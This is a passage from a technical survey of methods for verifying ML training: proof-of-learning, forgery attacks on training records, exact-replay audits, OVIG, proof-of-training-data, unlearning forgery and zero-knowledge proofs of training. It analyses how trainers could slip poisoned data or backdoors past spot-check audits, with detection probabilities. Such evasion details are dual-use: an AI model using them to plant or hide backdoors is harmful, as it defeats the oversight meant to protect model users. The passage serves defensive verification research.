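Zhang and colleagues also noticed that errors in honest replays are larger early in training and shrink later. A single threshold must be loose enough for the noisiest stage, which makes it too loose for the rest of the run. They suggested tightening the threshold as training proceeds, but expected that a forger could adapt.

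The seven researchers who proposed the protocol in 2021 re-examined it with Congyu Fang in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that the earlier attack worked only under some settings. On the harder of the two small datasets, it had relied on 100 steps between checkpoints and a threshold of 10% of the distance between unrelated models. The attack failed when they reduced these to 10 steps and 1%, which a verifier is free to do.

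But they also found a forgery that passes under any fixed threshold, even if the verifier replays every segment. Creating each recorded update takes no more computation than running the network once on a batch. The forgery works because a fixed threshold doesn't account for how far the weights should have moved. The honest step of the spam filter is about 0.212 long, so with a threshold of 0.25, a record in which the weights never moved would pass. A verifier can lower the threshold, but honest replays start to fail if it is too low, and a forger can always make the recorded changes even smaller.

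Replaying only the segments with the largest changes also failed, because the trainer controls the size of the changes. When the verifier replayed five segments per epoch, the forgers kept every invalid segment out of the sample. Jia and colleagues had mentioned this danger in 2021 and suggested adding some random checks.

Fang and colleagues propose a threshold that depends on the size of the update: the replay error must be smaller than both the recorded change and the replayed change. In the spam filter, the recorded change has length 0.166 and the replayed change has length 0.212. The error of 0.206 is larger than the recorded change, so the record fails. A record with no change also fails. The rule also forces the directions of the two changes to be less than 60 degrees apart. It stopped every attack known at the time, but nobody has proved that it stops all attacks. Fang and colleagues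 did prove, under mild assumptions, that a smallest threshold exists for any desired rate of accepting honest steps. They don't know how to calculate it, because the rounding noise depends on the hardware and software.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a record as valid if each set of weights lies within a tolerance of what the training rule produces from the previous set and the recorded batch. A record can therefore be valid even if the trainer did not compute the weights in that order or use those data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version of proof-of-learning that withstands attackers as still unsolved.

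### Judging between rival records

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security 2025), tried to end the cycle of schemes and attacks by classifying the possible forgeries. They assume that a thief knows no way to train the model with less computation than honest training unless he uses the stolen weights, and cannot find data that produce a chosen weight change with less computation than a training step. The thief must then manipulate the training algorithm or invent the data. A manipulated algorithm leads to the stolen weights almost regardless of the data, so the path of the weights reveals less about the data than in honest training. Chang and colleagues prove a version of this using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

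Chang and colleagues' repair lets the verifier check a training record without the trainer's data. The verifier takes pieces of the recorded path and constructs artificial examples that would move the weights along them. It then trains new models on these examples and tests the models on a small set of real data. If the record is honest, the artificial examples should resemble real data, and the new models should do well. Chang and colleagues report that the scheme resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes, and that it worked better with larger models and more complex data.

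This method settles ownership disputes. The verifier compares the records of rival claimants and believes the one whose artificial data give the most accurate models. The method doesn't help a customer who has only one trainer and wants to know whether that trainer used the declared data. It is also a poor way to detect a few poisoned examples, because they would probably make little difference to the accuracy of the new models.

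### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a threshold. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Occasionally, though, two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 becomes 2 but 2.5001 becomes 3.

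The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor who repeats the run copies the decision. Copying every decision would cause errors. If the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both should get 2, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1, so the trainer marks such cases in the log as ones to ignore.

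With this method, every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights, which rounding without the log was not enough to achieve. The tests covered a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and the language model GPT-2, with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

Identical weights have identical hashes, so the trainer can put the hashes of all checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publish the root. The scheme is "optimistic", which means the customer accepts the model by default and calls in an auditor only on suspicion. The auditor repeats the run and builds a second tree. If the roots differ, the trainer and auditor compare hashes further down the trees until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For 78,000 checkpoints this takes about 17 rounds, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A judge then repeats only the short stretch of training before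 that checkpoint to find out who is wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

The prototype made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is the bigger problem, because the log takes about 18 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 MB for ResNet-50, which is as much as ResNet-50's weights. The full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would need roughly 7 TB. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting.

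A dishonest trainer could also round borderline values whichever way suits it. Srivastava and colleagues expect this to give the trainer little control, because such values are few and it still has to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. They also leave open how to extend the method to training spread over many machines, which is how companies train large models. The auditor has to see the data and weights and, for a full audit, repeat the entire run.

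### OVIG: comparing gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to approximate replay but compares gradients instead of weights. It is meant for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model. Before the job starts, somebody runs a short stretch of the declared training honestly on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. These differences set the limits for the audit.

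OVIG sorts the differences across all the checked weights and applies limits at the median, the 90th percentile and about twenty other points, in both absolute and relative terms, because a single total could hide a large change in a few weights. In tests on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, limits calibrated on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. At that rate, an honest company would fail about one in ten audits of 25 segments. OVIG triples the calibrated limits when it is used in practice.

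The audit has a fixed order:

1. The customer publishes the data, settings, random seeds and limits.
2. The company trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root of them on a blockchain.
3. A random number that becomes public only afterwards determines which intervals a committee will replay.
4. The committee members replay those intervals and vote. If any interval fails, the company loses its fee and part or all of a deposit.

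The random choice in step 3 deals with one weakness of the 2021 protocol, because the company can no longer steer the committee towards valid segments.

Su and colleagues tested four kinds of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing with less precision than declared, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every manipulated interval that it checked. They also tested an attacker who knew OVIG's limits and stayed just within them while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. Without any check, this attack changed 86% of the chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, but under OVIG's limits it changed none. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the attack succeeded every time against a test based on the distance between weights.

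Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the attack. In a separate experiment on an image classifier, all ten targeted manipulations succeeded, while accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Verification reportedly adds 14.3% to the computation needed for training. This figure excludes the initial calibration and comes from a modelled run of a million steps that fine-tunes a small part of Qwen3-4B (24.9 million weights), with a committee of five replaying 25 of 500 intervals. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. Su and colleagues calculate that the method of Srivastava and colleagues would need over a thousand times as much storage in this setting, and 4.75 times the extra computation.

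The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. If the company manipulates a single interval, there is a 95% chance that the committee never opens it. OVIG relies on the deposit to deter this, and Su and colleagues give a formula for how large the deposit must be. Suppose a backdoor in one interval is worth $10,000 to the company and saves it no computation. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of failing an honest audit, the deposit has to exceed 0.95 × $10,000 / (0.05 − 0.005), or about $211,000, minus the fee for the job. Their example requires a deposit of $493. A deposit may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but the customer cannot know what a backdoor is worth to a saboteur, and so cannot know how large a deposit to require.

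### How many steps to replay

Let f be the fraction of steps that the trainer altered. A step chosen at random is unaltered with probability 1 − f, so k independent choices all miss the alteration with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of detection is

1 − (1 − f)^k,

provided that the trainer has committed to the record before the choice and that the replay recognises an altered step whenever it meets one.

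| Altered steps | Chance of detection with 100 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | about 30,000 |

A trainer who skips a tenth of the work is therefore easy to catch, however long the run. Poisoning is harder to find because it needs so few steps. If an insider slips 250 planted documents into 250 different steps of a million-step run, 100 replays have about a 2.5% chance of finding one of them, and a 95% chance requires about 12,000 replays. These figures also assume that a replay can detect one substituted document in a large batch, whereas the smallest omission in OVIG's tests was a tenth of the batch.

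Replaying long intervals makes it easier to hide alterations that lie close together. Suppose the insider alters 100 consecutive steps out of a million, all within one of OVIG's 500 intervals. If the verifier opens 25 intervals, it replays 50,000 steps but has only a 5% chance of including the altered interval. If it could instead replay 50,000 single steps chosen at random, it would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one altered step. But the trainer would then have to save a checkpoint at every step, which would increase storage from 46.5 GiB back to 90.6 TiB.

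No number of replays helps if the poison is already in the declared dataset, because the verifier trains on the same data.

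## Showing which data a model was trained on, and which it was not

A verifier has only enough compute to replay a small part of a training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a test that needs little enough compute to apply to every segment between two checkpoints. They had in mind regulators and customers who might want to know whether a company trained a model on texts about hacking, or used the safety data it advertises.

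### The problem

Choi and colleagues call this problem proof-of-training-data. The trainer hands over a record containing the final weights, the dataset, the settings and the checkpoints. With high probability, the verifier should accept an honest record and reject any record that names a different dataset from the one used to train the model. This must hold against any cheat with feasible computing power, whereas proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats who use less computation than the original training took.

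Nobody has a practical protocol for large models that meets this definition. Choi and colleagues concede that a check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few records. They test their own protocol against a list of attacks but do not prove it secure. The verifier also has to see the data and weights, so the trainer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret.

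### An order the trainer cannot choose

People who forged training records in earlier work picked convenient starting weights or invented examples that pushed the weights where they wanted. Choi and colleagues take away both freedoms by computing the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so that it can train on the same data more than once. Public random number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last examples in this order form a held-out set that the trainer does not train on.

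Changing one character in one record changes s, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the records. Anyone designing an example for step 500 needs to know the weights at that step, but those weights depend on the example. The method needs a large dataset because a small one has too few possible orders. Four spam records have only 24, so a trainer could try different values of r until it got the order it wanted.

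### What a checkpoint has just memorised

The verifier still has to find out whether the trainer followed the prescribed order. A network fits an example unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it for an example d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average error of W on the held-out set − error of W on d.

Suppose the held-out examples have an average error of 3.3 before and after a segment, while the error on d falls from 3.3 to 3.0. M then rises from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that d was in the segment. A single example is weak evidence, so the verifier averages M over a sample.

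Choi and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for a piece of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. When they tested the same model against a different data order, the pattern disappeared. They found the pattern again in the Pythia models, whose developers published the exact data order. It was clearer in the model with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The pattern seems to weaken towards the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

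The rise in M also gives a limit on how much declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier picks a small fraction p, such as 10%, and finds the value below which the rise falls for 10% of the held-out examples. Examples that the trainer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below this value too. If α is the skipped fraction of the segment, then

α ≤ (share of declared examples below the value) / (share of held-out examples below the value).

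If only 2% of the declared examples fall below the threshold, the trainer skipped at most about 2/10 = 20% of the segment. A high result doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to replay.

### Attacks on the test

In one attack, the trainer joins the first half of one run to the second half of another to keep the data from the second run's early segments out of the record. Choi and colleagues made such a record by switching runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data recorded before it. A trainer can hide the jump by inserting mixtures of the two sets of weights as extra checkpoints. The extra checkpoints gave a normal-looking error curve on the held-out set, but they had not memorised the data that supposedly produced them.

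The experiments on omitted data skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The limit on α distinguished even the 5% case from honest training, using only 1% of the data. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, excluding replays.

Secretly added data are harder to find because the verifier has no examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to a segment, or 5% more text as computer code, the memorisation test did not detect the addition. The weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, however, and a replay confirmed the difference. A modest addition to a few segments would still escape detection, as would a few hundred poisoned documents. Choi and colleagues also leave unresolved how to detect small direct edits to the weights, combinations of attacks, and a trainer who disguises a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate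 than declared. Their protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because its data do not exist before training starts and so cannot determine the seed.

### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model can show every expected sign of having memorised the declared data and still have learned from undeclared poisoned data. Their system therefore records every update. It multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, hashes this list before and after each step, and requires the hash after one step to match the hash before the next. It also replays randomly chosen steps.

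Different sets of weights can produce the same short list, but the list makes small edits difficult. If the list for the spam filter were the sum of its three weights, somebody who changed one weight would have to change another to keep the sum the same. Liu and Sharma prove that in a large network, any edit that leaves the list unchanged must change many weights, and they expect random replays to catch such edits more easily. Because the replays are spot checks, a trainer who alters very few steps may still escape detection.

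The system also hashes the data used in each step, so a verifier can check whether a particular text was in the training data. Liu and Sharma want to use this to show that a model did not train on the questions of a test it is later graded on. A hash only finds exact matches, though, so the check would probably miss a reworded question.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures depend on the strong assumption that the trainer cannot imitate, extract or modify the program that signs the record. The program runs on the trainer's own machine, and only obfuscation, which makes code hard to understand, protects it. Liu and Sharma could have used a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but they chose obfuscation for speed.

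Other researchers also have the trainer commit first, but use cryptography for the checking. In ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about both. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer also commits in advance to the data and the path of training.

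### The same step from different data

Sometimes the main thing to show is that a model was not trained on certain data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data, and notes that the trust would have to check that a developer had not first trained on a private collection. Under European privacy law, people can also ask a company to delete their data. Removing the influence of such data from a trained model is called machine unlearning.

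Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with or without a given example can produce the same weights. Comparing the company's weights with those of a model trained without the deleted data therefore cannot prove whether the company trained its model on that data.

The spam filter gives a small case. With all weights at zero, each record pushes the weights for links, earlier messages and b by label times input:

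| Record | Links | Earlier messages | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −1 |

A batch of A and D gives the same average as a batch of B and C, (1.5, −1.5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, both lead to the weights 0.15, −0.15 and 0. If the sender of record A asks for its deletion, the trainer can leave the filter unchanged and claim to have trained it on B and C, and a replay of the step will confirm the claim.

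Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The model's owner keeps all the checkpoints and replaces only the batches that contain the unwanted example. This is much easier than inventing a whole training record, because the owner already has the real one. As in proof-of-learning, each replayed step may miss the recorded checkpoint by a small distance ε.

They also prove that forging becomes likely with large batches. The average update over many examples is close to the average over all possible examples, so any two large batches from the same source give similar steps. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, added up over all weights, and let b be the batch size. If the forger has n other batches to choose from, the probability that at least one of them reproduces a given step to within 2ε is at least

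(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ), where q = σ²/(bε²).

This approaches 1 as b grows. The result assumes that all examples come independently from the same source and that the verifier tolerates some error. The batches may have to be enormous, since with σ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula guarantees nothing until b exceeds 100 million.

Forging worked better in their experiments than this suggests. They used LeNet-5, an image classifier with about 62,000 weights, and MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each training step that used a certain image, they drew random batches without it and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that a company can only show that it carried out a particular deletion procedure, because neither the weights nor the checkpoints can prove that an example was not used in training.

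### How exact a forgery has to be

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reply that two updates that differ by 10⁻⁶ are still different. They ask when a forger can match a step exactly. Let g₁ to gₘ be the gradients of all m training records at one checkpoint. For each record, z is 1 if it appears only in the real batch, −1 if it appears only in the forged batch, and 0 otherwise. An exact forgery needs

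z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + zₘgₘ = 0

with at least one z different from 0. In the first step of the spam filter, the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 for A, B, C and D solve this.

In the second step, no other batch gives the same update. At the weights 0.15, −0.15 and 0, the four examples push the weight for links by 1.6, 2.1, 0 and −0.7, so a forgery would need 1.6 z_A + 2.1 z_B − 0.7 z_D = 0. Each z can only be −1, 0 or 1, so all three must be 0. The batches could then differ only in C, but C changes at least one other weight, so the updates would not match. If the trainer used A in the second step too, it cannot produce an exact forgery of the whole training record from these four examples.

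Trying all combinations of records is impossible for a real dataset. Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), describes a test that uses the last binary digit of each number. In any exact forgery, these digits must add up to an even number for every weight, across the records that differ between the batches. A computer can use linear algebra to check whether any selection of records meets this condition. If none does, there is no exact forgery. The test took about 21 minutes per checkpoint for networks with millions of weights. All 55 checkpoints in the main experiments passed, including 25 from LeNet-5 on MNIST, the setting in which Thudi and colleagues had produced approximate forgeries.

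The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Thudi and colleagues allow a small error, while Baluta and colleagues allow none and assume arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, in which the order of addition makes no difference. Baluta and colleagues also consider only replacement batches from the same training set and only one step from a known checkpoint, so a completely different run could still end at the same weights.

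In a talk announcement, Baluta presents this work as a way to settle copyright disputes "beyond reasonable doubt". A court would first need the company's full training record, and the company would need to have trained the model with the kind of arithmetic the method requires. Neither seems likely in a dispute over a model that already exists.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, study the case between these extremes, where the verifier allows only for rounding noise. They replayed honest training steps of four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and compared the errors with those of known forging attacks. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, replacing a whole batch caused errors at least 10,000 times as large as the noise, so an informed verifier would notice.

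Replacing one example in a large batch is easier, especially if the model already fits that example well, because its gradient is then tiny. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that speeds up training, the error from replacing one example in a batch of 100 was sometimes no larger than the noise. Replacing a single example is the relevant case when one person asks for one record to be deleted. However, the attack worked better at some points in training than at others, and a forger has to succeed at every step that used the record.

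The verifier also has to allow for differences between types of GPU. In one test these differences reached about 10⁻⁶, roughly the size of the error that Thudi and colleagues reported for their forgeries.

### Proving that a deletion took place

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, follow the advice to check the procedure. The company and its users first agree on how to train and how to delete. The company then keeps two lists of hashes, one for the current training records and one for deleted records. After each round of training or deletion, it commits to the model and both lists and publishes a proof of three things:

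- The new model results from applying the agreed procedure to the old one.
- The list of deleted records has not lost any entries.
- No record is on both lists.

Anyone who asked for a deletion also gets a proof that their record is on the second list. The proofs are SNARKs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct. The verifier can check them without exchanging further messages with the prover.

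The scheme is secure if a dishonest company cannot prove that it deleted a record, have that record in the training set in a later round, and still pass every check on its commitments and proofs. The definition makes "in the training set" precise by requiring a method of extracting the underlying datasets from any company that can produce valid proofs. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a company's chance of cheating in this way is negligible if the proof system is secure and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A company that brought a record back would need it on both lists, which contradicts the third statement above.

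The proofs require too much computation to be used on large models. The table shows how long the training proof took for 100 examples with ten features each, on a server with two processors.

| Model | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network with 2 hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
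| Neural network with 4 hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 weights. For linear regression, proving the deletion of ten examples took 4 minutes 58 seconds when the company retrained from scratch, and 2 minutes 18 seconds when it used "amnesiac" unlearning, in which the company stores the weight change caused by each record and later subtracts it.

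The procedure that takes less computation can give a poor result even when the proof is valid. Suppose the spam filter trains first on A alone and then on B alone, with a learning rate of 0.1. A changes the weights by (0.4, 0, 0.1). The filter now scores B at 1.3 instead of 1, so B changes the weights by (−0.09, −0.03, −0.03). Subtracting A's contribution leaves only this second change, and the filter scores B at −0.33 and lets it into the inbox. Training on B alone would have given weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and a score of 1.1. B's update corrected what the filter had learned from A, so A still affects the weights after its deletion.

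Retraining from scratch avoids this only if the company cannot choose the batches. Otherwise it could pick batches of permitted records that imitate the old training steps, which *zkUnlearner* (2025) treats as a separate forgery game. Deriving the batch order from a hash of the remaining data, as Choi and colleagues do, would prevent this.

The game also treats two records as the same only if both the user and the data match, so a company can put a photograph back under another user's name, or with one pixel changed, without violating the definition. The company could also keep a copy of the old model and still use it to answer questions. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave that problem to proofs about which model produced an answer.

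## Zero-knowledge proofs of training: from small networks to language models

Eisenhofer and colleagues needed 24 minutes to prove the training of a network with about 50 weights. Others have since proved training steps of an image classifier with 10 million weights and fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion. With such a proof, the verifier doesn't have to repeat any of the training and never sees the data or the weights. But making the proof can take the trainer thousands of times as long as the training.

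### What the proof establishes

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined the zero-knowledge proof of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The trainer publishes a commitment c_D to the dataset and a commitment c_M to the finished model. The proof then shows that the trainer knows a dataset D, a model M and two random strings r and s that satisfy

c_D = Commit(D, r), c_M = Commit(M, s) and M = Train(D).

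Train is the declared algorithm. The verifier receives its description, which covers the network architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The description should also fix the random seed, since otherwise the trainer could run the algorithm many times with different seeds and keep whichever result it preferred.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to the decision-tree method XGBoost, requires anyone who produces a valid proof to know a suitable dataset and model. A proof that such a dataset merely exists would be worthless, because there are far more possible datasets than hashes. For almost any weights, some dataset probably leads to them and has the published hash, even though nobody could find it.

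The equations don't mention whether the labels are true, so a trainer who commits to a mislabelled dataset can still make a valid proof.

### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. This arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter. The number −15 becomes p − 15, and fractions must first be scaled up to whole numbers.

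This example uses the second training step of the spam filter, with all values in hundredths. After the first step, the weights are 15, −15 and 0. The labels are 100 for spam and −100 for wanted mail. The table shows how each record contributes to the change in the weight for links, where E is the label minus the score.

| Record | Links | Score | E | E × links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
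| B | 3 | 30 | 70 | 210 |
| C | 0 | −60 | −40 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −30 | −70 | −70 |

The last column adds up to 300. Averaging over four records and multiplying by the learning rate of 0.1 amounts to dividing by 40, which gives 7.5. Since this is not a whole number, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r with

40q + r = 300 and 0 ≤ r < 40.

The solution is q = 7 and r = 20, so the weight for links rises from 15 to 22. Without the limit on r, the prover could choose q = 0 and r = 300 and leave the weight unchanged, or pick almost any other update.

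Garg and colleagues point out that a similar rounding must follow each multiplication of two scaled numbers, because the product is scaled twice. Rounding and limits are awkward for proof systems, which are built for additions and multiplications. The rounding also makes the proven calculation slightly different from the usual floating-point one.

### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

Nearly all the work in a training step is computing sums of products like the one in the last column. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so the four terms above need two rounds.

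First, give each record an address made of two bits: A is (0,0), B is (0,1), C is (1,0) and D is (1,1). Two formulas reproduce the columns for E and for links (L) at these addresses:

E(a, b) = (1 − 2a)(40 + 30b)

L(a, b) = 4 − 4a − b + 2ab

For example, E(1,0) is −40 and L(1,1) is 1, as in the table. The formulas also have values at points that belong to no record, such as (3,2), and the protocol uses those values. The prover commits to both columns and claims that E × L, summed over the four addresses, is 300. The numbers here are small enough that we can ignore the division by p.

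1. The prover adds up over b only and sends the result, g(a) = 370 − 1040a + 600a². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 370 − 70 = 300.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say a = 3, and calculates g(3) = 2650. The prover now has to show that E(3, b) × L(3, b), added up over b = 0 and b = 1, is 2650.
3. The prover sends h(b) = 1600 + 200b − 750b². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1600 + 1050 = 2650.
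4. The verifier picks another random number, say b = 2, and calculates h(2) = −1000. The prover opens the commitments at the point (3,2) and reveals that E is −500 and L is 2. Their product is −1000, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 340 instead, to push the weight up by one more hundredth. It then has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 340, such as 390 − 1040a + 600a². At a = 3 this gives 2670, while the true value is 2650, so the next polynomial must also be false, and the final number doesn't match the commitments. The false claim passes only if a false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the verifier's random number. Two different polynomials of degree two agree in at most two places, so the soundness error is at most 2/p per round and 4/p in total, which is negligible for a 256-bit prime, a common size.

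A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, although the prover still has to work through all the terms. To open a column at a point like (3,2), the prover needs a polynomial commitment, which comes with a short proof that the revealed value fits the hidden column. The polynomials g and h would leak information about the data, so zero-knowledge versions hide them in commitments too. The prover can calculate the "random" numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check.

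For a matrix product C = AB, each entry of C is a sum over k of A(i, k) × B(k, j). Rather than check every entry, the verifier picks random values u and v in place of the row and column numbers and runs one sumcheck on

C(u, v) = sum over k of A(u, k) × B(k, v).

If a single entry of C is wrong, this equation fails for almost every choice of u and v. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the sumcheck takes 12 rounds, after which the verifier needs one value from each matrix instead of the full matrices that Freivalds's check requires. Training requires about three times as many of these products as running the model, because each product in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer.

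### Lookup tables for everything else

Networks also use functions that are neither sums nor products. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The usual way to prove that such a function was computed correctly is to make a public table of all valid input-output pairs and prove that every pair in the calculation appears in it.

For inputs from −2 to 2, the table for ReLU contains (−2,0), (−1,0), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair (x, y) into x + 10y, which gives −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. Suppose the network applied ReLU to the numbers 2, −1 and 2. The prover's pairs become 22, −1 and 22, and the prover declares that it used the table entry 22 twice and the entry −1 once. The verifier picks a second random number, say 5, and the prover shows that

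1/(5 + 22) + 1/(5 − 1) + 1/(5 + 22) = 2/(5 + 22) + 1/(5 − 1).

If a prover claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, it would have 9 in place of −1, which gives the term 1/14, and no entry in the table supplies that term. The prover has to commit to its pairs and counts before it learns the random numbers, because otherwise it could invent false pairs that fit. Both sides of the equation are sums, so sumcheck can verify them even when there are millions of pairs. The same method enforces the limit on the remainder r, using a table of the numbers from 0 to 39.

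### Logistic regression and the shortcut through the optimum

Garg and colleagues built a proof for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum like the spam filter's and converts it into a probability. They used succinct proofs for additions and multiplications, and a technique called MPC-in-the-head for rounding. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates several people who carry out a calculation together, each with a share of the data that looks random. The prover commits to everyone's notes, and the verifier asks to see the notes of a few people chosen at random, because cheating would leave a contradiction in somebody's notes.

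Garg and colleagues used a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 inputs each, 4 GB in total. Training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds for the part that depends on the model and 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, which the trainer can reuse for other models trained on it. The first proof took about 4,200 times as long as the training, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. Switching from ordinary numbers to whole numbers modulo a 128-bit prime alone slowed training by a factor of 11.5. The proof was under 350 MB, and the verifier needed less than half a minute to check it. An earlier attempt by other researchers, with a general-purpose proof system and a linear model, had run out of memory at 2,000 records.

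*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) skips the training steps altogether. Instead of M = Train(D), the trainer proves that M is close to the best possible weights for D. Suppose the error, as a function of the weights, curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, and let w* be its lowest point. Then for any weights w,

distance from w to w* ≤ (length of the gradient at w) / μ.

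If μ is 0.1 and the gradient at w has length 0.001, then w is within 0.01 of the optimum. The trainer only has to prove one gradient calculation over the dataset, however many steps the training took.

This argument requires the error to have a single lowest point and a known minimum curvature, and the spam filter's error has neither. In each of its four records, the links and earlier messages add up to 4. The weights 0.15, −0.15 and 0 therefore give the same four scores as 1.15, 0.85 and −4, so both sets fit the training data equally well. But a message with four links and four earlier messages scores 0 with the first set and 4 with the second, which marks it as spam. The usual remedy in linear and logistic regression is to add μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the error, which guarantees a curvature of at least μ.

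For a neural network, a near-zero gradient doesn't prove that the model was trained only on the declared data. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different list of weights but the same outputs, so the training loss normally has more than one lowest point. The gradient can also be close to zero far from any optimum. A network with a backdoor may fit the declared data as well as a clean network does, and its gradient is then just as small.

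### Kaizen: one proof for many steps

For neural networks, the trainer has to prove that the training steps were carried out correctly. *zkDL* (2023) did this for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 examples. It reports less than a second of proving time per update, though *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts it at tens of seconds. If the trainer makes a separate proof for every step, longer training gives the verifier more to download and check.

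*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that lets a verifier check a training run up to any step by checking only that step's proof. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can turn it into equations and prove that too. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is correct and that a verifier would accept the proof for step 1. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance and can attach a proof to any checkpoint.

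Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. Each training step took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with a general-purpose method for chaining proofs, and the prover needed 27 times less additional memory. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset.

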